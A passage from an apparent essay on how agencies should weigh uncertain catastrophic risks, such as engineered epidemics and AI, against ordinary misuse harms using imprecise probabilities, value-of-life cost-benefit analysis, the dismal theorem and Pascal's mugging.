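The two approaches can also give different results when new information arrives. Fagin and Halpern use a puzzle in which one of three prisoners, chosen at random, will be pardoned and the other two executed. Prisoner A asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the jailer truthfully names B. If A is the one pardoned, the jailer could have named either B or C. Let α be the chance that he names B in that case. A's chance of a pardon is now α/(1 + α), which is 1/3 if the jailer chooses by tossing a coin, and anything from zero to 1/2 if nobody knows how he chooses. A set of probabilities gives this whole interval, while Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, which is correct only if the jailer names B whenever he can, and the puzzle doesn't specify that.

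Before the jailer spoke, A's chance was exactly 1/3. Afterwards it is an interval, so learning something has made the estimate less precise. Philosophers call this dilation. Because of it, the agency cannot use an interval's width to measure how little evidence there is. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can also leave a wide interval, even though each has supplied evidence.

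For harms with records, analysts can often calculate the interval. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, shows how to do this when data are missing. Suppose the agency asks companies whether hackers broke in last year, 60% reply, and 10% of those say yes. The overall rate is 6% if none of the other companies had a break-in and 46% if all of them did. The interval is 40 percentage points wide because 40% of companies did not reply. The agency can get a single figure, 10%, by assuming that companies that did not reply are like those that did, but victims may have reasons not to reply. Manski uses the term "law of decreasing credibility" for the principle that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

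Sets also help with the dependence problem in fault trees. If two safeguards each fail one time in ten, the chance that both fail is 1% if they are independent. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

An analyst who starts with the interval from zero to 100% for a catastrophe without precedent, as an honest one might want to, cannot narrow it with evidence. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The result raises a starting probability of 1% to 9% and one of 50% to 91%, but it leaves zero and 100% unchanged, and the probabilities between them still fill the whole range. To learn anything, the agency must start with a narrower range, such as 0.1% to 50%, which the same result would change to about 1% to 91%. Somebody must then justify the 0.1% with no more data than a forecaster would have for a single number.

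### Does a decision imply a probability anyway?

Bayesians object that a person who has to act cannot remain imprecise. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti took a person's probability to be the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet. He assumed that anyone who refuses to buy at some price must be willing to sell at it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, the statistician C. A. B. Smith questioned that assumption in 1961, and Peter Walley later built a theory without it. Someone who puts an event's probability between 10% and 80% could pay up to $10 for a ticket worth $100 if the event happens, sell the ticket for $80 or more, and do neither at prices in between.

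Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that someone who uses an interval instead of a single probability can pass up a guaranteed profit. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it does not. Bet B, offered immediately afterwards, wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a single probability of rain will take at least one, since A has a positive expected value below 60% and B has one above 40%. For someone with the interval 10% to 80%, A is worth $12.50 on average at 10% and −$5 at 80%, while B is worth −$7.50 and $10. Many proposed rules for intervals would allow this person to refuse both bets. Always using the midpoint, 45%, would prevent this, but Elga points out that the interval would then serve no purpose.

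Chandler replied in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga had not established his conclusion. At least one rule for intervals forbids refusing both bets, as Elga later acknowledged, but the rule has strange consequences in other problems. Elga's example is a warning to an agency that approves projects one at a time. It matters less to an agency that sets its whole budget at once, because that agency can see that the two bets together pay $5.

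We can also infer less from a decision than the objection suggests. If the agency cares only about expected money and pays £10 million for a measure certain to prevent a £1 billion loss, it is acting as if the probability of the loss were at least 1%, which could mean 2% or 60%. More decisions would narrow the range, and the Bayesian can fairly complain if those decisions contradict each other, for example if the agency refuses to pay £5 million for equally good protection against the same loss.

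### A narrow interval beside a wide one

Suppose that £10 million spent on fighting fraud would prevent losses of between £30 million and £50 million. The same money spent on preparing for an engineered epidemic would reduce the damage by £50 billion if the epidemic came, and the evidence allows any probability from one in 100,000 to one in 100. The expected saving from preparing is then between £500,000 and £500 million. The midpoint of that range is about £250 million, which would make preparing for the epidemic the better use of the money. The geometric mean is about £16 million, which would make fighting fraud better. The evidence gives no reason to prefer either average, so an analyst who reported only one figure would be making the choice for the agency without showing it.

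The interval also shows what the agency needs to find out. Preparing for the epidemic saves more than the fraud programme if the probability is above one in 1,000, and less if it is below about one in 1,700. Researchers therefore need only evidence that moves one end of the interval past these thresholds, not the exact probability. A trial showing that novices fail at an essential step even with AI could provide it. Without such evidence, the agency needs a rule for choosing between programmes whose intervals overlap.

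A wide interval is not itself a reason to spend more. Lohn expects that high Plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policy, but Plausibility is high whenever there is little evidence against a claim, as it is for almost any danger that nobody has studied. A narrow interval is not itself a reason to put fraud first either, because the agency may know the saving precisely and the saving may still be small.

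The fraud interval may also be too narrow, since it is based on past losses. The engineered epidemic would be misuse too, so an agency that decided to put misuse first would still have to compare the same two intervals.

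## Pricing a catastrophe with cost-benefit analysis

Fraud mostly costs its victims money, while the main harm from an engineered epidemic would be deaths. To compare these harms in a single calculation, an agency needs a price for reducing the risk of death. American agencies have long used such a price in rules on road safety and air pollution, and some economists and philosophers now apply it to AI.

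### The value of a statistical life

Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It describes only how people trade money against small risks, not what anyone would pay to rescue a particular person or the price at which someone would agree to die.

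Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life: asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or observing what they spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra employers pay for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wage data, and European agencies mainly on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current value of $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012 because prices and incomes have risen. The Environmental Protection Agency, however, decided to stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets limits on air pollution, as Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing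 air pollution*.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than annual American GDP per head, about $85,000. Jones points out that the payment protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, so people could spread the cost over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives.

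The multiplication probably overstates what people would pay. Researchers usually measure the value with risks of around one in 10,000, and a 1% risk is a hundred times larger. Someone who would readily pay $1,000 to avoid the smaller risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid the larger one, and each further dollar is harder to give up once the payments cut into food and rent.

### Jones's model

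Jones allows for this in a model of a typical person who divides an income y between consumption c and spending x on reducing the risk. At the end of a period of, say, ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, V is the value of life after the period, and β discounts it because it comes later. At the best choice, the last dollar is equally valuable in either use:

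u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming slightly less, and the right side is the gain from a slightly better chance of survival. The person should keep spending until one more dollar lowers the risk of death by only one in ten million. If each of 340 million Americans spends that dollar, they spend $340 million in total and save an expected 34 lives, or $10 million per life.

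Jones rearranges this condition to give the share of income, s, that should go on reducing the risk:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones guesses that it is at least 0.01 and takes 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the risk over two decades. The value of life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180 years of consumption. The result is

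0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Jones presents 1.8% as a lower bound, but it is one only if the spending works at least as well as he guesses. Of the numbers behind it, only the 180 comes from measurements. The result would be the same if the spending were ten times as effective and the risk a tenth as large. Effectiveness also depends, as Jones acknowledges, on how much people already spend, and by his definition it is zero when they spend nothing.

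For the full calculation, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part, and spending another year's GDP would eliminate half of what was left of it. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%. If spending can remove at most a fifth of the 1% risk instead of half, the best share is 5.9%. These figures give no weight to future generations. Including one generation the size of the present population raises the 15.8% figure to 29.5%.

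Since nobody knows the inputs, Jones also drew them at random 10 million times, with the risk between zero and 2% and the portion of it that spending could remove between zero and 100%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs and exactly zero in 33.1%.

A run gives zero when even the first dollar spent on safety would bring more satisfaction as consumption. Jones approximates the condition as

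ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years, and W is what people would pay to remove all of it, in years of GDP. In the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above one. Making the spending a fifth as effective lowers it to 0.6, and cutting the starting risk from 1% to 0.1% lowers it to 0.3. Because the factors multiply, one very low draw is enough to bring the best spending to zero.

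The model's risk includes both misuse by bad actors and harm from AI itself. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones described the worst cases as a bad actor with an AI-engineered virus and a superintelligent AI that wipes out humanity, perhaps without malice. The model combines both risks in a single probability, so an agency can't use it to decide how to divide money between stopping misuse and keeping AI under control.

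### A problem with the units

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with Jones's valuation of the risk. He calculates that people would pay 60% of one year's GDP to remove all of the removable risk. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes two-thirds of that risk. By his valuation, that reduction is worth only about 40% of one year's GDP.

In slides from August 2025, Jones summarised the baseline as spending a year's GDP to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $85,000 per person, that costs $34 million per expected life saved. Even at the first dollar, where spending reduces the risk most, the cost is about $25 million per life, well above the $10 million that Jones thinks a life is worth.

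The discrepancy appears to come from measuring the value of life in years of consumption but spending as a share of income over a ten-year period, which counts ten years of sacrifice as one. When both are measured in years, the 3 in the condition above becomes 0.3, and the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. Far more than a third of the random runs would presumably give zero too.

Large spending could still be justified if the risk is higher. The correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so the 8.3% of GDP that Jones finds for a risk of 0.5% would instead apply to a risk of 5%. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which 5% was the median answer to one question. The justified spending would then rise from nothing at a risk of 1% to 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5%, and forecasters' estimates of the risk differ by much more than that.

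### What the money would buy

The effectiveness of prevention is even harder to estimate than the risk, because the analyst has to imagine both the catastrophe and how to prevent it. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, asked what the investment would consist of. Jones had drawn a comparison with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States lost about 4% of GDP while facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. But the deaths and the costs of prevention were much clearer for COVID than for AI.

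The economist Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, argues that slowing AI down is the only known method of dealing with the risk from superintelligent AI. The main loss would then be the delay in new medicines and higher incomes, whereas Jones takes the growth from AI as given. Spending meant to reduce the risk could also increase it. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) observed that many people trying to reduce the risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. Jones's formula excludes this possibility because it assumes that more spending never raises the risk.

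In a newer model, presented in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a laboratory can take computing power for safety research either from its customers or from research on stronger AI. In the main calculation, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during a period of rapid progress, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% or from 25% to 14%, depending on the starting risk. Gan describes the inputs as risk judgements rather than estimated probabilities. The point at which taking computing power from research becomes the smaller sacrifice is the same for both starting risks. A laboratory can therefore decide when to switch to that source without settling how large the danger is, but it can't decide how much computing power to give safety research that way.

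Asteroid defence is a useful comparison because astronomers can estimate the risk and engineers have tested a remedy. In 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) supposes that American spending of about $3 billion has halved a yearly risk of 2.4 in a million that an asteroid destroys the United States. Over ten years this saves about 4,000 expected lives, at roughly $0.75 million each. The estimate treats an asteroid that would destroy one city as if it would kill the whole population. Excluding such asteroids raises the cost to about $1.2 million per life, still far below $10 million.

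If further spending worked equally well, the government could spend much more on asteroid defence before the cost per life saved reached what agencies accept elsewhere. Chevalier suggests it may not have done so because people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths, or because they find tiny risks hard to judge. Countries may also leave the expense to one another, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Free-riding could be worse with AI, because a country that ignores safety may also gain from developing AI faster.

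### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test

While Jones asks how much a society should spend in total, Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular set of projects is worth its cost to the United States. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations count for nothing. Some advocates appeal instead to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that many citizens reject this premise, and that a government that followed it consistently would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk.

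They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their probabilities for the next 100 years come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 = 17%

This is about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

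The projects include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that searches wastewater for new germs, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley expect them to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then has three steps:

1. A cut of 0.1 points, multiplied by a 5/9 chance of dying in the catastrophe and by 330 million Americans, saves about 181,500 expected lives.
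2. At $7 million per life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the government pays at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost by about 60%. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive, and those life-years alone are worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley consider a cut of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

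Most of these inputs are cautious, but no experiment or record supports the assumption that the projects would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds that match what is known about ours, and they claim that the projects would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. With their other assumptions, the projects break even if they cut the risk by about 0.062 percentage points. Removing a thirtieth of a 1.85% risk seems achievable, but if the true risk is ten times lower, the projects would have to remove a third of it to break even.

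The result also depends on how the analyst values life. Shulman and Thornley mention an alternative of $100,000 per year of healthy life, which lowers the benefit to about $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, an older threshold they reject as out of date, the package as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test, although they believe many of its parts would still pass.

A package of projects can pass a cost-benefit test even if some of its parts would fail it. The items Shulman and Thornley list cost about $320 billion in total, of which around $300 billion is for defence against epidemics. AI safety gets at most $10 billion, although AI accounts for more than half of the assumed risk. If the AI and nuclear projects produced two-thirds of the benefit, the epidemic defences would return only about $215 billion and would fail the test on their own.

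Shulman and Thornley also argue for those defences from the cost of a past pandemic, which requires no forecast of an unprecedented event. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The defences would cost about $30 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so the defences would need to prevent a fifth of them to achieve that reduction. The margin is narrow, and the historical record is very short.

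### Cost per expected life

A project passes a cost-benefit test if its benefits exceed its costs. An agency with a fixed budget has to turn down many projects that pass, so it also needs to compare them with each other. The benefit of averting several catastrophes is not simply the sum of the benefits of averting each one, but cost per expected life saved is a reasonable starting point for comparing two small programmes.

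Suppose that a misuse programme and a catastrophe programme each cost $100 million. The misuse programme protects hospitals from hackers and saves 20 expected lives, at $5 million each. The catastrophe programme lowers the chance of an epidemic that would kill a million of the country's people. The programmes tie when

reduction in the chance × 1,000,000 = 20

or at a reduction of one in 50,000.

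| Reduction in the chance of the epidemic | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Passes at $10 million per life? | Better than the misuse programme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $1 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 50,000 | 20 | $5 million | Yes | Tie |
| 1 in 80,000 | 12.5 | $8 million | Yes | No |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | $100 million | No | No |

If the catastrophe programme cuts the chance of the epidemic by one in 80,000, it passes the cost-benefit test, but the agency would save more lives by spending the money on hospitals. If the epidemic has a 1% chance of happening, the programme can save as many lives as the hospital spending by removing one five-hundredth of that risk. If the chance is only one in 100,000, the programme would save fewer lives than the hospital spending even if it removed the risk entirely.

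Analysts should count money losses on both sides or on neither. Suppose the misuse programme also prevents $60 million in ransomware losses, and the epidemic would also cost $5 trillion in lost output. With lives at $10 million each, the misuse programme is worth $260 million and preventing the epidemic is worth $15 trillion, so the tie moves only slightly, to about one in 58,000. Counting only the ransomware losses would put it at about one in 38,000.

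The same comparison can be made using published estimates for biological weapons, where bad actors cause both the ordinary and the extreme harm. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, expect about one small attack a year that kills up to tens of people, a 10% yearly chance of one that kills tens to thousands, and a 1% yearly chance of one that kills thousands to tens of thousands. If attacks of these three sizes typically kill 20, 1,000 and 20,000 people, the expected toll is 320 deaths a year worldwide. A programme that prevented a tenth of them would save 32 lives a year.

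Millett and Snyder-Beattie also offer several estimates of the chance that a biological catastrophe ends humanity. They give weight to future generations, which raises the problems of multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The table counts only the 7 billion people alive when they wrote, and shows how far an equally expensive programme would have to cut the risk of extinction to save the same 32 lives a year.

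| Source of the estimate | Yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths a year | Cut needed to tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on dangerous germs, low estimate | 1.6 in 100 million | 112 | 29% |
| Research on dangerous germs, high estimate | 8 in 10 million | 5,600 | 0.6% |
| Power law fitted to terrorist attacks | 1.4 in a million | 9,800 | 0.3% |
| Survey at a 2008 conference | About 2 in 10,000 | 1.5 million | 0.002% |

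The estimates for research on dangerous germs include accidents as well as misuse, and they assume that one in 10,000 pandemics caused by such research would end humanity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call that figure somewhat arbitrary and the survey answers probably unreliable. An official who trusted the survey could fund the extinction programme with almost no evidence that it worked, while one who trusted the lowest estimate would need evidence that it could remove more than a quarter of the risk.

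## Where expected value breaks down

An expected value can guide a choice only if the probability-weighted sum approaches a fixed number as the analyst includes rarer and worse outcomes. It usually does, because the probabilities shrink faster than the losses grow. If the losses grow faster, either the sum has no limit or the rarest outcome included determines it. Economists encountered this problem while studying climate change, and philosophers encountered it in thought experiments about tiny chances of vast rewards.

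### The dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) found that, under common assumptions, there is no finite limit to how much a society should give up today to guarantee one more unit of consumption in a future that climate change might ruin. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

One assumption is that an extra unit of consumption adds satisfaction worth C^−η, where C is consumption as a share of today's level and η measures aversion to risk. If η = 2, the extra unit is worth four times as much as it is today to someone whose consumption has halved, and a million times as much to someone left with a thousandth. Its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

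The other assumption concerns what people can learn. Suppose the natural logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. Someone who knew the curve's average and spread could safely ignore its far tail. But people have to estimate the spread from limited data, which may by chance contain no extremes. Averaging over all the spreads the data allow gives a different curve, Student's t distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has a heavy tail. With ten observations, a known average and a standard assumption about earlier beliefs, an outcome six estimated standard deviations below the average has a chance of about one in 15,000, compared with one in a billion if the estimated spread were exactly right.

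The theorem holds because, under Student's curve, the value of extra consumption eventually rises faster than the probability of the loss falls. If the estimated standard deviation is one unit on the logarithmic scale and η = 2, each further unit of loss multiplies the value of extra consumption by 7.4. Between 20 and 21 units below the average, the bell curve falls by a factor of about 800 million, so probability times value drops almost to zero. Student's curve falls by a factor of only 1.7, so probability times value grows more than fourfold. It keeps growing as losses get larger, which makes the expected value infinite. With more observations the growth starts at larger losses, but no finite number of them prevents it.

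Weitzman concluded that analysts who leave out the tail may be leaving out the most important part, though he did not conclude that society should spend everything on the climate. Based on 22 studies, he guessed that there was a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and he admitted that the guess was crude.

### Putting a limit on the loss

The Yale economist Nordhaus (2009) replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), shows how odd the assumption about satisfaction is. If it were right, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in a number with a million zeros.

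A heavy tail also does not by itself make the expected loss infinite. Suppose the chance that consumption falls to a share c of its present level, or lower, is proportional to c^a. The expected loss of satisfaction is then finite if η is less than a + 1. Nordhaus estimated a from steep falls in consumption and output, including those in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and got values from about 2.3 to 4.5. If a is 3, the loss is infinite only when η is at least 4, which he considered higher than people's actual aversion to risk. This evidence is not decisive, because with a at 2.3 the threshold drops to 3.3, and *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) gives a range of 1.5 to 4 for estimates of η. Most of those disasters also struck while much of the world was unharmed, so they are poor evidence about a global collapse.

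Pindyck, an economist at MIT, took a more direct route and capped the value of an extra unit of consumption, which may be enormous to starving people but is not infinite. In his model, warming of T degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its present level, a much harsher assumption than usual. The value of an extra unit stops rising once warming reaches a chosen level. He compared a thin-tailed and a heavy-tailed curve for warming, both with about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. With η = 2, his formulas give these expected values for an extra unit, where 1 is its value today:

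| Warming at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

If the analysis caps possible warming at 5°C, the thin tail justifies more spending on prevention than the heavy tail does, because it makes two or three degrees of warming more likely. Raising the cap to 20°C reverses this result. An analyst therefore has to choose the cap before concluding that either tail justifies more spending.

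Weitzman had included a cap of his own. He set a lowest level of consumption, below which people die, and tied it to a number λ that works like the value of a statistical life but applies to civilisation. With η = 2, the share of its consumption that a society would give up to remove a probability q of catastrophe is

share = qλ / (1 + qλ)

To remove a 0.5% risk, a society would pay 33% of its consumption if λ is 100, 83% if λ is 1,000 and 98% if λ is 10,000. A λ of 100 roughly matches estimates for an individual life, about a hundred times yearly consumption. Weitzman thought the figure for civilisation should be much higher, but nobody has measured it. The cap removes the absurd result about asteroids, since even with λ at 10,000 a society would pay only 1% of its consumption to remove a one-in-a-million risk. For risks near 1%, the cap replaces an infinite answer with one that depends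 mostly on λ.

Weitzman's main point in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) was that results depend on assumptions about extremes. He argued that economists should show officials how much their results change with these assumptions, rather than hide the problem behind one precise figure. Society also has a limited budget and faces several potential catastrophes at once. Pindyck imagines twelve, each of which would justify spending 10% of GDP if it were the only one. Society cannot spend 120% of GDP, so it must spend less on protection against each.

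### Pascal's mugging

A catastrophe could kill at most about 8 billion people now alive, but there is no agreed maximum for the number of lives lost if future lives count too. Philosophers illustrate the problem this creates with a story called Pascal's mugging, named after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it worth betting on God.

An unarmed stranger asks an official for £10 and promises to use magical powers to save a thousand lives. The official puts the chance of this at one in a trillion and refuses, because £10 would buy only a billionth of an expected life. The stranger then raises the promise to 10³⁰ lives. If ordinary programmes save a life for £2 million, the official should now pay unless the chance is below about one in 2 × 10³⁵. The stranger can always promise more lives, and it is hard to see what evidence could make anyone so certain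 that the promise is false.

One answer is that the probability assigned to a promise should fall at least as fast as the promise grows, since someone able to save 10³⁰ lives must be far rarer than someone able to save a thousand. This rule would let the official refuse the stranger, but only if it held for every possible promise and the official kept applying it even when the stranger produced impressive evidence.

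Refusing all such gambles also has drawbacks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of about 99.8%, and so on. Each swap looks like a bargain because it multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999, which raises the expected number of years by a factor of 9.99. But after 693 swaps the ticket has about a 50% chance of being worthless, and after 50,000 it has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

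Beckstead and Thomas prove that every way of ranking gambles must be reckless, timid or inconsistent. A reckless ranking puts any chance, however small, of a large enough prize above any certain good. Other philosophers call nearly the same property fanaticism, and expected value has it whenever value is unlimited. A timid ranking allows someone to turn down an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a tiny drop in the chance of winning it. An inconsistent ranking can place A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

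### Ways to refuse the gamble

The most natural way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on value, or on the utility that represents it. Once a prize is close to the limit, the devil's later offers add almost no value. However, the conclusion can depend on the limit chosen, as it does with climate change. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion is worth 8 lives if the limit is today's population, and 10 million lives if the limit is 10¹⁶ future lives.

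Any limit also makes some clear improvements look worthless. A timid agency might consider a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people. Beckstead and Thomas connect the two plans by small steps. The first step improves the original plan so that it saves 10,000 people in 99 of every 100 cases where it would have worked, and 999 in the remaining case. The second step raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. Each further step likewise multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After 1,000 steps, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. An agency that still considers the original plan at least as good must therefore deny that at least one of the steps is an improvement.

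A limit also makes decisions depend on lives that nobody here can affect. If distant galaxies already hold a great many good lives, total value may be so close to the limit that lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing. For catastrophes, the agency would need a limit on badness. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible, because further years of misery do not seem to matter less than earlier ones.

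Another response is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. But whether a risk falls below the threshold depends on how the analyst divides the outcomes. Suppose an agency ignores anything less likely than one in 10,000. It would take seriously an engineered epidemic with a chance of one in 2,000. But if an analyst lists the 20 equally likely germs that could cause it separately, each has a chance of one in 40,000, and the agency ignores them all.

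In a repair that Beckstead and Thomas describe, the analyst ranks the outcomes from worst to best and uses the most extreme ones at each end, up to a fixed total probability, only to break ties. The result then doesn't depend on how finely the analyst divides the germs. But with the total set at 1%, the agency would give almost no weight to any catastrophe less likely than that, however many people it killed. The result also depends on the period each decision covers. An agency that decided year by year would disregard a yearly risk of one in 200, even though the chance over 50 years is 22%.

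Someone who would rather save ten lives for certain than take an even chance of saving nine or eleven is averse to risk. Such a person will discount the stranger's long odds, but the stranger can make up for this by promising more. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, cautious people give less weight to a small chance of a good outcome. If they square the probability, one in a million becomes one in a trillion, and the stranger needs a prize only a million times more valuable. Under ordinary expected utility, being averse enough to risk to refuse every offer amounts to putting an upper limit on utility.

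Risk aversion makes the problem worse for losses because it adds weight to the worst outcomes, which is how Weitzman's expected value became infinite. To keep tiny chances of vast losses from dominating its budget, an agency would have to be willing to gamble with catastrophes, and few people would want that from an agency that exists to prevent them.

### Total risk and marginal effect

The catastrophic risks in actual policy debates are far more likely than one in 10³⁵. Jones's benchmark for AI was 1%, and people insure their homes against fires that are less likely than that. Kokotajlo (2018) argues in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is difficult to find a view that undermines the case for mainstream projects to protect the far future without also undermining the case for wearing a seatbelt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors. On a short drive, a seatbelt has far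 less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving the driver's life. Kokotajlo also considers it naive to put preventing extinction above everything else even when the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

The agency, however, can only fund projects that might reduce the 1% risk rather than eliminate it, perhaps by one in 50,000 or by one in a billion. To compare projects, it needs to know this marginal effect, not the total risk. Nordhaus uses asteroids as an example. The largest ones may account for most of the expected loss, but if no policy could stop them, they don't affect which policy is best.

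The distinction also weakens the dismal theorem, because Weitzman calculated the value of only the first extra unit of future consumption. Suppose a society stores food to eat only if next year's harvest fails completely, and the chance of that is 1%. With η = 2, the first grain in an empty store is infinitely valuable, yet the best share of this year's food to store is only about 9%. That share is √q/(1 + √q), where q is the chance of failure, so it falls to 0.1% if the chance is one in a million.

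Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, finds this criticism too hasty. The store works because it delivers food for certain, whereas cutting emissions only makes extreme warming less likely. If the remaining probability of extreme warming has a heavy enough tail, the expected loss is infinite under every policy. This happens when η is above 1.5, if damage grows as the square of the warming and the likelihood of extreme warming follows one published curve. Millner concludes that the way to avoid this result is to change the assumption about satisfaction near zero consumption, which again means deciding how bad a catastrophe would be.

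The best argument for looking at the total risk is that anyone can make a marginal effect look negligible by dividing the work. Suppose 1,000 projects would each lower a 1% risk by one in 200,000. Together they would cut it to 0.5%. An agency that ignored effects smaller than one in 100,000 would reject every project, but it would accept the same work as a single programme. Any test of whether the odds are too small to matter should therefore apply to the whole programme. Each project still has to justify its share of the money, and the size of the total risk is not evidence that a project works.

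That evidence may be impossible to get for very small effects. Crash records show that seatbelts save lives, but nobody can tell a project that lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by one in a billion from one that raises it by the same amount. Suppose an official is 51% confident that such a project helps and 49% that it does equal harm. The expected reduction in risk is one in 50 billion, or 200,000 lives if 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake. If the official's confidence that it helps drops to 49%, the same calculation gives an expected loss of 200,000 lives. Making a decision that depends on this difference is close to Pascal's mugging, though acting on a 1% risk of catastrophe is not.

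## Decision rules that need no agreed probability

An agency that cannot agree on the probability of a catastrophe may still be able to estimate the losses under each spending plan if the threat were real and if it were not. Some decision rules use only those losses, while others use a range of probabilities instead of a single figure.

The numbers below are invented. They show total losses in billions of pounds, including a price for deaths. Fraud and hacking cause losses in both states, and no plan prevents all the damage from the catastrophe.

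| Plan | Loss if the threat is not real | Loss if the threat is real |
|---|---|---|
| All effort on misuse | 20 | 1,000 |
| All effort on catastrophe | 220 | 700 |
| Split | 60 | 760 |

The split comes close to the best plan in both states because the first pounds spent in each area prevent the most harm.

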